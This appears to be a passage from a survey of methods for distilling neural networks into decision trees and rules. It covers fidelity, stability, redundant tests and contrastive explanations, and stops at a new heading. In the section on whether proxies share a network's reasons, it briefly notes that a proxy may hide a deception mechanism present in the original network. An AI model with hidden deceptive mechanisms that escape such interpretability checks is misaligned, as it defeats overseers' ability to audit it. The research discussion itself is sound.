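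Training rarely produces such tidy weights. In an example from Baugh and colleagues, an AND unit has five conditions, two with weights of size 6 and three with weights of size 2. The older translation method rounds all the weights to the same size and writes one rule that requires all five conditions. But the unit's sum equals the largest weight minus twice the total weight of the conditions that fail, so the unit stays on as long as that total is below 3. It therefore needs both strong conditions but only two of the three weak ones, which makes it an m-of-n test like those in TREPAN. The new method writes this test as three rules, one for each pair of weak conditions, and each rule also includes both strong conditions.

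This makes the translation more accurate on nine of ten data sets. On the mushroom data, the old translation lowered the F₁ score by 0.316 and the new one by 0.029. The table shows the six data sets that are not simulations of gene networks.

| Data | F₁ before translation | F₁ of the rules | F₁ of a decision tree | Rules | Branches of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk (a logic puzzle) | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.877 | 4 | 49 |
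| Breast cancer | 0.718 | 0.765 | 0.766 | 5 | 18 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 4 | 18 |
| Diabetes survey | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.871 | 28 | 31,394 |
| Cars | 0.963 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 26 | 109 |
| Forest cover | 0.859 | 0.823 | 0.914 | 39 | 868 |

The rules are much shorter than the decision trees, but they are clearly more accurate only on the logic puzzle. A tree with 31,394 branches probably wasn't seriously pruned, and a smaller one might have been about as accurate. For forest cover, an ordinary neural network supplies the conditions in the rules, so a reader knows how the conditions combine but not what they mean. The translation can also be slow, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit.

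Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, give the weights a direct meaning. In an AND unit, a weight of 0.8 means an 80% probability that the condition is necessary, and −0.8 means an 80% probability that its opposite is necessary. A condition with positive weight A that holds with probability c contributes the factor 1 − A(1 − c), and the unit multiplies these factors. A condition that is certainly necessary and certainly absent contributes 0, which makes the whole product 0, while a condition with a weight of 0 contributes 1 and has no effect. The multiplication assumes that the conditions are independent. Each unit also has a term to account for relevant facts missing from the data.

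Their network was trained only to tell from finished games of tic-tac-toe whether X had won, and it recovered the rules of the game exactly. An earlier logic network with a weighted sum as its last layer spread the same knowledge over many units, and its rules were harder to read. Tic-tac-toe suits the method because the true rule is a short OR of ANDs over inputs that already have names.

### A maintenance rule with one test

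Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, trained a soft decision tree directly as a controller, without copying a neural network. Each year, the tree chooses among doing nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation and replacement for a bridge's steel girders. Its inputs are the shares of the girders in each of four conditions, from good to severe.

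Turning a soft tree into an ordinary one can change its answers. Moayyedi and Yang make the splits gradually sharper during training. On artificial test data, the accuracy of a soft tree trained without this step fell from 90.4% to 83.1% when they replaced its probabilities with yes-or-no splits. With gradual sharpening, accuracy stayed at 91.8%. A neural network of similar size reached 97.8%.

They also penalise large weights, which leaves many nodes with no real test. Afterwards they delete these nodes, remove paths whose conditions contradict each other, and merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action. The bridge controller began with 9,216 adjustable numbers and ended as a single test:

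repair if 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0, and otherwise do maintenance,

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the girders in the best and second-best condition. In simulations, this rule had an average lifetime cost of 1,594, compared with 1,541 for a neural network, so readability cost about 3.5%. In a second set of simulations, two conventional methods cost 1,759 and 2,133 and the rule 1,591. The more expensive of the two treats the whole bridge as if it were in its most common condition, which is a considerable handicap. The costs and the effects of repairs are also largely assumptions, and Moayyedi and Yang warn against using the rule before bridge owners have checked them.

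Because the rule is explicit, an agency can add to it. Moayyedi and Yang added a requirement to rehabilitate whenever more than 10% of the girders are in the worst condition, and the average cost fell to 1,561.

Even this rule takes some work to read. It amounts to repairing whenever less than about 70% of the girders are in the best condition, because the shares cannot add up to more than 1 and so the share in the second-best condition hardly affects the result. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second-best, but with 60% of the girders in the best condition and 40% in the second-best, the formula gives repair.

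## Whether a proxy that agrees with the network shares its reasons

If a bank keeps its network and uses a tree only to explain it, the bank needs to know whether the tree's rules are also the network's. Suppose again that 5% of applicants have collateral, while half have a steady income and half a clean record, all independently. A full tree for this bank starts with income and needs four tests, two of which ask about collateral. If the bank prunes those two to shorten the tree, the remaining rule is to approve applicants who have both a steady income and a clean record. This tree disagrees with the network only on applicants who have collateral but lack a steady income, a clean record or both. They are 5% × 75% = 3.75% of applicants, so the tree's fidelity is 96.25%. No other tree with two single-condition tests has higher fidelity, yet this one omits collateral, the only attribute that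 is enough for a loan by itself.

The tree's fidelity also depends on who applies. If c is the share of applicants with collateral, fidelity is 1 − 0.75c. It falls to 62.5% when half the applicants have collateral and to 40% when 80% do, although neither the network nor the tree has changed.

Researchers disagree about how much a proxy's high fidelity shows about the original network's reasoning. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a proxy and its original agree closely in their predictions and the explanations derived from them, and takes this as confirmation that the proxy "preserves the reasoning logic of the original model". *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes training 8,922 proxies, one for each medical code in the data, and calls a proxy trained on a model's outputs "faithful by design".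 Barez and colleagues object that two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms, so a proxy may contain mechanisms that the original lacks. They add that failing to find a mechanism for deception in a proxy does not show that the original lacks one.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a reason. A reason can be a condition that would change the answer if it were different, or a step in the network's computation. A proxy that agreed with the network on every possible input would show which conditions matter, because it would predict the result of any change to the input, but it would not show the network's steps. Two loan networks with quite different hidden units can give identical answers. In practice, people measure fidelity on a sample, and a proxy can score high on the sample and still have even the conditions wrong, as the pruned tree did.

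### Agreement without copying

A proxy and a network may agree simply because both are usually right. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained models that are right in 55%, 75% and 95% of cases. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second agrees with the third more often because it is more accurate, even though neither it nor the first was trained to copy the third.

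To separate agreement due to copying from agreement due to shared accuracy, Stanton and colleagues trained other students to copy an unrelated teacher and measured how often these students agreed with the original teacher. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they often agreed with it nearly as much as the students trained to copy it did.

The students also matched their teachers less closely than one might expect, since in the basic experiments both had the same design and a perfect copy was possible. With a small network for handwritten digits, the student gave the teacher's answer on over 99% of test images. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training data. The highest agreement for a student trained to copy five combined networks was 86%.

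Students failed to match the teacher even on the images they were trained on, so too little data was not the main cause. In one experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then found that a good copy of the teacher existed but that training usually could not reach it. They started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 37.5% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, the student reached nearly 100% agreement, but with 25% it settled on a much worse solution.

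This explanation applies to students that learn by gradient descent, which include soft decision trees and logic circuits but not ordinary trees. An ordinary tree more often falls short because it is too small, but comparison with an independent model is just as useful for trees. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, grew some trees to copy a random forest and others of the same depth from the true labels. Both kinds agreed with the forest in about 80% of cases or more, with no significant difference between them, which suggests that much of the copies' fidelity did not come from being trained to copy the forest.

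Agreement on the network's mistakes is better evidence of shared reasons than overall agreement, because accuracy alone does not produce it. The trees for fifth-degree polynomials passed this check, but Towell and Shavlik's rules for DNA did not reproduce most of their networks' mistakes.

### Inputs from somewhere else

A proxy is often applied to inputs unlike those used to build it. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, measured how this affects rules extracted from a five-layer network. Their data covered defendants released on bail in two US states, pupils from two school districts, and patients from two Californian counties. They built the rules with data from one state, district or county and tested them on data from the other.

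They compared an existing method, MUSE, with their own, ROPE. MUSE looks for a small set of rules that match the network on the data as it stands. ROPE looks for rules R that keep

max over δ in Δ of the average disagreement between R(x + δ) and B(x + δ)

as small as possible, where B is the network, x an input, and Δ a set of shifts that change a few input variables by a limited amount. The algorithm cannot try every shift, so it tries a random sample. It counts a rule as wrong for an input if any of these shifts leads the network to a different answer from the rule's. A second version of ROPE first divides the data into subgroups and finds separate rules for each. The table shows fidelity on the data used to build the rules and on data from the other place.

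| Data | MUSE, same place | MUSE, other place | ROPE, same place | ROPE, other place | ROPE by subgroup, same place | ROPE by subgroup, other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% | 59% | 64% | 61% | 82% | 77% |
| School | 66% | 51% | 65% | 63% | 73% | 71% |
| Health | 79% | 61% | 73% | 69% | 84% | 78% |

MUSE's rules lost 15 to 18 percentage points of fidelity. With two possible answers, a proxy that always gives the network's more common answer matches the network at least half the time, so 51% fidelity is close to worthless. Some of MUSE's loss may be overfitting, because the "same place" figures come from the data used to build the rules. ROPE lost only two to six points, but its fidelity with a single set of rules was lower to begin with.

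Proxies made by simplifying a network's internal workings have the same problem. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the internal numbers that determine which earlier brackets influence a prediction. With four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

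A different simplification let only one earlier bracket influence each prediction. It matched the original network well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A proxy can therefore make a network look either worse or better at unfamiliar tasks than it is. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in networks trained to complete Java code and then tested on JavaScript, PHP or Go. One of the simplifications, which replaces internal values with the centre of the nearest cluster, has also long been used to extract rules from networks, though none of these proxies is a tree.

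It is hard to predict on which unfamiliar inputs a proxy will diverge from the network. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted a weighted sum to a network that predicts Californian house prices. The weighted sum accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions in the middle 80% of the income range and about as much in the highest tenth, but only 29% in the lowest tenth. In a second experiment, on medical insurance costs, a weighted sum accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's output but missed the part that made the network more accurate than a simpler model. It predicted the true costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a weighted sum fitted directly to the data.

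*ShapShift* (2026) uses a tree distilled from a network to explain why the network's average prediction differs between two populations. Trees grown in the usual way, by reducing Gini impurity, left more of this difference unexplained than trees grown specifically to explain it. The gap was moderate on home-loan data and very large on diabetes data, so a tree that copies individual predictions well may still poorly explain a difference in their average.

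### Correlated inputs and rival trees

Lakkaraju and colleagues give a simple example of a proxy that has perfect fidelity to the network but uses the wrong variable. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the data. The network outputs "yes" if x₂ is at least 0, and the proxy outputs "yes" if x₁ is at least 0, so they agree on every case. If the two inputs later vary independently and each is negative half the time, agreement drops to 50%.

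The correlation does not have to be perfect. At a bank where income and record usually go together, only 2.2% of applicants might have a steady income but neither a clean record nor collateral, and 1.8% a clean record but neither of the other two. The proxy "C or A" would then have a fidelity of 97.8%, and "C or B" would have 98.2%. Each proxy omits a different one of the network's conditions.

In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) repeatedly distilled the same random forest into decision trees, using breast cancer data. Some trees began with the largest radius of the cell nuclei and others with the largest perimeter. For a roughly round nucleus, each nearly determines the other. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) removed the largest perimeter from the available variables, and its method rebuilt the explanation with the largest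 radius and related measures. Of the patients selected by either the old rule or the new one, 86% were selected by both.

The power-grid tree from Dmitruka and Freivalds may be another case, because it relied on connections where its network relied on line loads. Connections affect loads, so both can carry the information needed for the same decision. The researchers measured how much each controller relied on an input by shuffling its values between states, and they caution that this method is less reliable when inputs are correlated.

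When many models are about equally good, statisticians call it the *Rashomon effect*, after a film with four conflicting accounts of a murder. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the effect is common where outcomes are noisy, as in lending and bail decisions. Distillation removes the noise in the labels, because most networks always give the same answer to the same input, but it doesn't remove correlations between the inputs.

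### How many queries a stable tree needs

When two proxies are almost equally good, chance decides which one a particular sample favours. Zhou, Xu and Hooker calculate how large the sample must be for a second sample of the same size to favour the same proxy with a given probability:

n > 2z²σ²/d².

In this formula, d is the difference between the proxies' average errors, σ² is the variance of that difference from one input to the next, and z is 1.645 for a probability of 95%. For "C or A" and "C or B", d is 0.004 and σ² is about 0.04, so the bank needs about 13,500 queries. If d were half as large, it would need four times as many. This calculation compares only two proxies, but a real tree usually has many rivals. Deeper trees need still larger samples because there are more possible trees and the differences between the closest ones are smaller.

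Zhou, Zhou and Hooker applied the same reasoning to each test in a tree. Their algorithm compares the best test at a node with its rivals and estimates the probability that a new sample would favour a different one. If that probability is above 10%, the algorithm generates more inputs, up to 500,000 per node. On each of eight data sets, they copied one random forest 100 times into trees with up to five tests on a path. For comparison, they grew trees from a single sample nine times the size of the training data.

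| Data | Different trees, single sample | Most common tree, single sample | Different trees, up to 500,000 per node | Most common tree, up to 500,000 per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Heart monitoring | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
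| White wine | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

With a single sample, the method produced 100 different trees in 100 runs on five of the eight data sets. Two trees counted as the same only if every test used the same variable and threshold. Even if each test came out the same in 95% of runs, a full tree with 31 tests would be identical in only about 20% of them. The unstable trees agreed with the forest about as often as the stable ones, so fidelity did not reveal the instability.

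Zhou, Xu and Hooker counted matching trees more leniently, ignoring differences in thresholds, and used smaller trees with up to three tests on a path. They started with 1,000 queries and allowed up to 100,000. The share of runs that produced the most common tree then rose from 44% to 100% on the mammography data and from 11% to 94% on the breast cancer data. They got similar improvements for rule lists, so the instability is not limited to trees.

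All these experiments copied random forests, although the method works for any model one can query. They also kept the forest fixed. If the same data could have produced a slightly different forest, that forest might have led to a different tree, and no number of queries to the original forest would reveal this.

### What defenders can reply

Larger samples answer part of this criticism because they reduce the role of chance. But a tree that is reproducible across large samples of the same kind can still leave out part of what the network does. At the bank where 5% of applicants have collateral, the best tree with two tests is "approve if A and B" no matter how many applicants are sampled. In the example with correlated income and record, enough queries will reliably produce "C or B", even though the network also uses A.

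They can also report fidelity separately for different groups of inputs. The pruned tree matches the network on 100% of applicants without collateral and on 25% of those with it, so reporting by group would reveal the fault. ROPE's results support this approach, since separate rules for each subgroup had the highest fidelity in both places on all three data sets. Choosing the groups is difficult, because ten yes-or-no inputs define 1,024 of them, and a bank that has pruned collateral from its tree may have no reason to single it out. An automatic search can help, but it has to include rare groups, which get little weight in the score TREPAN uses to choose where to expand the tree.

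A more modest reply is that the tree describes only how the network behaves on a particular kind of input. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) defines the proxy relative to a data set. The proxy and the classifier may disagree on anything outside that set, so the paper allows a different proxy for each data set.

This claim is defensible, and it is enough for tasks such as forecasting how many applications the network will approve next month if the applicants stay similar. It is not enough for advising someone the network has refused, because the pruned tree implies that only income and record can help, when collateral would have been sufficient. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* suggests that experts may prefer to replace the model with a sufficiently accurate proxy, as Rudin recommends, and then it would no longer matter whether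 the two share reasons. As long as the network makes the decisions, the proxy's rules should be read with caution, because researchers have shown that a proxy with high agreement can hide a feature the network uses.

### Tests that could settle the question

One test is to build known rules into a model and see whether the extraction method finds them. Lakkaraju and colleagues replaced the network with a readable set of rules built from one state's bail data, then extracted rules using the other state's data. Of the original rules, the extraction method MUSE recovered 4.4 on average and ROPE recovered 6.2. ROPE did better, but these averages don't show how much of the original either method missed. The stand-in's rules are known for certain, whereas a network trained on known rules may have learned something slightly different. But the stand-in is also probably simpler than a real network,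 and so easier to recover.

Another test is to change one input and check whether the proxy predicts how the network's answer changes. If we give collateral to every applicant who lacks it, the network changes its answer for 75% of them, while the pruned tree predicts no change for anyone. This makes it obvious that the tree is missing a rule about collateral, even though collateral was rare in the original data.

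Lakkaraju and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. If a proxy's average error stays below ε under every shift in Δ, then the effect of changing one input by an allowed amount differs between proxy and network by at most 2ε on average, because the proxy can be off by ε before the change and by another ε after it. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small. Even the best of ROPE's rule sets disagreed with the network on 16% of the original data, so the two effects could still differ for almost a third of inputs.

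Changing one input at a time is harder to justify when inputs are correlated. Testing whether a model relies on the radius or the perimeter of a nucleus would require enlarging one while keeping the other the same, which is impossible for a circle. The model will still return an answer, but for an input that can never occur. If two variables always vary together, it arguably makes no practical difference which one the model uses, but it can matter when they only usually do, like income and record.

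When a proxy's rules refer to a network's internal units, researchers can test the rules by changing those units. Barez and colleagues propose treating the proxy as a *causal abstraction*, in which each node corresponds to something inside the network, and changing a node should have the same effect as changing its counterpart. They suggest training proxies to meet this condition as well as checking for it afterwards. This method cannot test a tree whose rules use only the inputs.

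Repeating the whole distillation shows whether the rules depend on chance, but a method that produces the same rules every time can still fail the other two tests. No method has done well on all three. The table shows the main results, with a dash where these experiments did not include that test.

| Method | Known rules | Changed inputs or units | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with up to 500,000 queries per node | Chose the one relevant input first in 500 simulated data sets | – | Same tree in 13 to 86 of 100 runs |
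| ROPE's rule sets | Recovered more rules than MUSE | Lost 2 to 6 points of fidelity in a new place | About 20% more alike than older methods' explanations after small changes to the data |
| Rules for OthelloGPT's neurons | – | Switching off matching neurons had about twice the average effect | – |
| AND-OR interactions | Overlap of 0.97 to 0.98 for AND effects | Match the output on masked versions of one input, largely by construction | 21% of the strongest interactions shared by two searches |

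Filling the gap in the first row would take little computation. Changing each of 20 inputs for 1,000 applicants takes 20,000 queries, a small fraction of the number Zhou, Zhou and Hooker allowed for a single test in a tree.

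## How to read the nodes, paths and alternatives

Even a tree that agrees with its network on every input can mislead someone who reads it too literally. The loan tree that tests income first is an example. It has five leaves and gives the network's answer for all eight kinds of applicant:

- if A and B, approve;
- if A, and not B, and C, approve;
- if A, and not B, and not C, refuse;
- if not A, and C, approve;
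- if not A, and not C, refuse.

An applicant with a steady income, a blemished record and collateral follows the second path. That path is a correct rule, because the network approves everyone who meets its three conditions. But the network approves anyone with collateral, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that the applicant needed the income, or even that the blemished record helped.

### Tests that make no difference

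Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show how to remove redundant tests. They call a set of conditions sufficient if every input that meets them gets the same answer. They then look for a *minimal* sufficient set, which stops being sufficient if any condition is dropped.

The algorithm starts with all the conditions on a path and drops one. It then walks through the tree from the root. Where the tree tests a variable that no remaining condition mentions, the walk takes both branches, and elsewhere it takes only the branch that fits the path. If the walk can reach a leaf with a different answer, the algorithm restores the condition. Otherwise it leaves the condition out and tries the next one. For the path "A, not B, C: approve", this takes three steps:

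| Condition dropped | Conditions left | Can the walk reach "refuse"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not B, C | No | Leave A out |
| not B | C | No | Leave "not B" out |
| C | none | Yes, by "not A, not C" | Restore C |

The minimal sufficient reason is therefore C. The check covers every combination of values, including those that never occur in practice, but one can add constraints to exclude impossible ones.

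To get the whole rule for approval, a reader can reduce each approving path in this way and join the results with OR. The path "A and B" keeps both conditions, and the other two approving paths reduce to C. The result is "C, or A and B", the rule we built into the network. The joined rule always approves the same applicants as the tree. Every applicant the tree approves meets the reduced version of their own path, and no applicant it rejects can meet any reduced path, because each reduced path guarantees approval.

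Singh and colleagues used a weaker simplification for neurons in OthelloGPT. It merges conditions only if they are about the same square and in the same path. It would leave "A, not B, C" unchanged, because showing that A and B are irrelevant there requires looking at the tree's other paths.

With numerical inputs, a condition can also be narrower than necessary. Izza and colleagues examined a published tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One of its paths sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of earlier offences, requires an age of at most 25, and tests for juvenile crimes. The algorithm drops the test for juvenile crimes but keeps the limits unchanged. Two or more earlier offences and an age of at most 25 are enough for the prediction, so the upper limit on offences is also unnecessary.

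### Why trees contain redundant tests

Three of the five paths in the loan tree contain redundant tests, as do two of the four paths in the tree that tests collateral first. Every tree for this network has redundant tests. Without them, the approving paths would be "C" and "A and B", and an applicant with all three attributes would follow both, but each input can follow only one path through a tree.

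Izza and colleagues prove that a path can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary tests. For example, a network might answer yes if at least one of ten inputs is on. A tree that reproduces this network answers yes if the first input it tests is on, and otherwise checks the other nine in the same way. Its longest path to a yes therefore has ten tests, with the first nine inputs off and the last one on. Only the last test is needed to justify the answer, but testing the inputs in a different order would not shorten the path.

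They also measured how common redundancy is in trees grown from ordinary data instead of from networks. With a tool designed to produce readable trees, limited to a depth of six tests, an average of 32.1% of paths were redundant. With an older tool, the figure was 46.9%. All 24 example trees they took from textbooks and papers had at least one redundant path, as did trees from programs that search for the best small tree. One such tree, for tic-tac-toe, has a path with five tests, although knowing that X holds the two corners on the right is enough to determine the prediction.

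Redundancy depends on the tree as well as the task. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) compares two trees that both classified mushrooms with 100% accuracy. In one, 80% of the 20 paths were redundant, compared with 50% of the 12 paths in the other.

The reduction can be large in deep trees. In a tree for thyroid data, Izza and colleagues reduced a path of length 40 to reasons with five or six features. Part of that reduction probably comes from repeated tests of the same feature, which are common in deep trees.

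They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations. That seems too strong, because their own algorithm solves most of the problem by removing redundancy from the paths. With the first tool, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds to train one. Their results give good reason to remove the redundancy before showing people the paths, but not to stop using trees.

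### Reasons that are not on the path

An applicant with all three attributes follows the path "A and B: approve", which does not test collateral, even though collateral alone would have been sufficient. In the tree that tests collateral first, the same applicant follows the path "C: approve", which does not test income or record.

Izza and colleagues leave out reasons that lie off the path, because such reasons do not explain the answer for everyone who follows it. For example, some applicants on the path "A and B" have no collateral, so collateral cannot explain the answer for all of them. Leaving these reasons out is sensible when the tree itself makes the decisions. But when the tree stands in for a network, the path an applicant follows depends partly on how the tree happened to grow, so a reader should look for reasons both on and off the path.

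To find them, the algorithm can start from all of the applicant's attributes instead of only those on the path. The result then depends on the order in which it drops attributes. If it drops A first, it ends with C, and if it drops C first, it ends with "A and B". Both are minimal, though C is shorter. Finding the shortest reason is computationally hard in general, and showing only one reason can hide many others. In the experiments, one path of length 10 had 39 minimal reasons.

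A sufficient reason also does not show what would change the answer. If the applicant with all three attributes loses their collateral, the network still approves the loan. It refuses only if they also lose their income or record. Izza and colleagues call a minimal set of changes that would alter the answer a *contrastive explanation*. A tree has at most one for each path with a different answer, so an algorithm can list them all quickly.

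One can work out the sufficient reasons from the contrastive sets, because each sufficient reason shares at least one attribute with every contrastive set. If a reason shared no attribute with one of the sets, changing the attributes in that set would change the decision while leaving the reason intact, so the reason would not be sufficient. Here the contrastive sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, and the sufficient reasons are {C} and {A, B}.

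Contrastive explanations are usually more useful to someone the network has refused. An applicant with only a clean record follows the path "not A, not C: refuse". The contrastive explanations are {A} and {C}, so either a steady income (A) or collateral (C) would change the answer. Income would be enough only because this applicant has a clean record, which the path does not mention. An applicant on the same path without a clean record would need both income and a clean record, or else collateral.

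### The order of the tests

The algorithm that grew the tree sets the order of tests along a path, so that order doesn't show that the network processed income first, then the record, then collateral. In the loan network with two hidden units, each unit adds up all three attributes at once.

For a network that answers yes if any of ten inputs is on, 3,628,800 trees of the same size match it perfectly, one for each order in which a tree can test the inputs. A perfect match with the network is therefore not a reason to prefer one order over another.

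A test's position near the root shows only that the test helped separate the network's answers on the inputs used to grow the tree. A reader who wants an order that corresponds to the network's layers needs layer-by-layer rules such as those of Trieu and Son.

### Filters and paths in soft trees

In a soft decision tree for images, one can draw a node's filter (its list of weights) as a picture showing which pixels push an image towards the right branch and which towards the left. A large weight matters only if its pixel varies, since a pixel blank in every image has no effect.

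Interpreting a filter also requires knowing which classes are still likely below its node. In a depth-4 tree for handwritten digits that Frosst and Hinton show, one of the lowest nodes leads only to leaves that predict 3 or 8. Its filter responds to ink in two areas where strokes would join the ends of a 3 to make an 8. A 0 or a 6 can have ink in the same places, so the filter is not a general detector of 8s. It distinguishes 8s from 3s only because earlier nodes have already sent most other digits elsewhere.

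All classes are still possible at the root, so its filter is seldom evidence for a particular answer. In the tree for Connect4, Frosst and Hinton found that the root separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre. They suggest that the two types of game develop so differently that the tree benefits from treating them separately. This is plausible as a claim about the game, but it does not show that the network makes the same distinction.

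Frosst and Hinton's explanations use only the most likely path. The more probable that path is, the better it summarises the tree's calculation. In a tree of depth 8, a path whose nodes are each 99% certain has a probability of 0.92. If the nodes are each 90% certain, the path's probability is only 0.43, so most of the probability lies on other paths.

The most likely path can end in a different answer from the most probable one across the whole tree. Suppose the root sends an image right with probability 0.6, and the next node splits it evenly between two leaves that both answer 3, so each has a probability of 0.3. On the left, one leaf that answers 8 receives 90% of the remaining 0.4, which gives it a probability of 0.36. The most likely path therefore ends in 8, although the leaves that answer 3 have a combined probability of 0.6. An explanation based on that path would also present the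 root's filter as a step towards 8, when the filter gave a higher probability to the branch leading to 3.

An explanation should give the path's probability and the answers of the next most likely leaves. If the path's probability multiplied by the leaf's probability for its answer is above 0.5, averaging over all leaves must give the same answer.

It is easy to test whether the network relies on the same areas as a filter. If the network also uses ink in the two areas to separate 3s from 8s, adding ink there to an image of a 3 should raise the network's probability for 8.

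### Four meanings of OR

Trees and and-or graphs list alternatives but combine them differently. The table shows what happens to an applicant with all three attributes. Its example for the part and-or graph is a hypothetical OR node with two children, one for collateral and one for income with record, each scoring 3.

| Where the OR occurs | What it does | Applicant with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
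| Paths of a tree that end in the same answer | Collects separate paths, only one of which applies | Follows only "A and B" |
| OR node in a part and-or graph | Takes the child with the highest score | The children tie, and the score is 3 |
| Root of an interaction and-or graph | Adds the effects of all interactions present | 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 |
| OR interaction | Adds its effect once if any of its variables is present | "A or C" adds 3, not 6 |

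Confusing these meanings leads to false explanations. Someone who reads the root of the interaction graph as a choice might report that the network approved this applicant because of their collateral instead of their income and record. The graph contains both effects and a −3 that corrects for counting both. Someone who reads a tree's approving paths as a complete list of the reasons for approving this applicant would miss the collateral.

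### Close choices and runners-up

Only the OR node in the part and-or graph chooses between scored candidates, so it is the only node where a reader can see which alternative came second and by how much. In the sheep's head example, the side view scored 7.8 and the front view 1.6, a gap of 6.2.

The runner-up also shows what decided the choice, which is much more informative than the winner's name alone. If a unit for the front view's right eye had scored 4 instead of −4.5 and fitted the same position, the front view would have scored 10.1 and won. So the program chose the side view largely because the second eye was missing.

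Lower in the graph, unit a was selected as the eye because it scored 4 and unit b scored 3. Using b instead would lower the side view's score by about 1, not counting any change in its spatial fit. The side view would still score well above the alternatives, so the choice between a and b hardly affects the final result.

Real gaps are harder to judge because each template adds up about 3,800 patterns, so an average difference of only 0.01 per pattern produces a gap of 38. The best way to judge a gap is to compare it with the gaps in images where a person has confirmed the right template.

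The gap can be small even when the head's position is clear, because the two best templates may describe almost the same appearance. In the example, the side view places the head at 52 and the front view at 53, so choosing the wrong template would barely change the head's position.

### Where the alternatives come from

The number of alternatives in a tree or graph depends on more than the network.

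In the part and-or graph, the number of templates depends heavily on the number of annotations. As the annotations for a part rose from 5 to 30, the average number of templates in Zhang and colleagues' graphs rose from 3.15 to 15.83, or about one new template for every two added annotations.

In an ordinary tree, the alternatives depend on the inputs used to query the network and on the limit on the tree's size. An alternative that applies to few applicants can disappear, as happened in the pruned loan tree. In a soft tree, the researcher chooses the number of leaves in advance. A tree of depth 8 always has 256 leaves, regardless of how many kinds of cases the network treats differently.

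In the interaction and-or graph, the alternatives depend on which variables the researcher masks. If the researcher treats "take it easy" as one variable instead of three, the AND disappears and the graph shows the phrase's meaning as the effect of a single variable.

The interaction graph also changes with the input. Ren and colleagues give the example of a group of pixels that shows a cat's head in one picture. Pixels in the same positions in a picture of a bus will probably have almost no joint effect. An interaction's absence from one image's graph is therefore no evidence about other images.

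The following table shows what a reader can conclude in each case if tests have shown that the structure agrees with the network or, for the part graph, that it locates the part well.

| Structure | What one can conclude about the network | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Tree path | On inputs like those tested, it usually gives this answer when the conditions hold | That it checks the conditions one by one |
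| Soft-tree filter | Among inputs that reach this node, these variables help to separate its answers | That it contains a similar filter |
| Part and-or graph | Its units carry information about where the part is | That it uses this information to classify, or distinguishes the same templates |
| Interaction and-or graph | Its output on this input changes by these amounts under these maskings | That hidden units correspond to the interactions |

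Ren and colleagues add that their effects describe how the network's input influences its output, not what causes things in the world. An effect of 3 for collateral does not mean that people with collateral are more likely to repay.

### A procedure for reading a rule

The steps below apply to a rule from a distilled tree. The example is the applicant who has a steady income and collateral but no clean record.

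1. Check how often the tree agrees with the network on inputs that reach this leaf, because a high average for the whole tree can hide a bad leaf. Only one kind of applicant reaches this leaf, and the network approves it, so agreement is 100%.
2. Write down the path: "A, not B, C: approve".
3. Drop the redundant tests. This leaves "C: approve".
4. Look for other sufficient reasons among the applicant's attributes. There are none, because "A and B" requires a clean record.
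5. Find the smallest change that would reverse the answer. Without collateral, the tree refuses this applicant.
6. Test both results on the network. Keep C fixed and try all four combinations of income and record. The network approves every one. Then remove the applicant's collateral, and the network refuses the loan. With too many inputs to try every combination, draw the others at random. If 1,000 draws produce no exception, the rate of exceptions among inputs drawn in this way is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence.
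7. Reduce the other approving paths and join them, which gives "C, or A and B". This puts the applicant's reason next to the other way of getting a loan.
8. State only what the checks support: "The network approves this applicant because collateral is enough, whatever their income and record. Without collateral, it would refuse them." Leave out any claim about the order in which the network considers the attributes or about its hidden units, since none of these steps examines either.

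## How well people understand the rules

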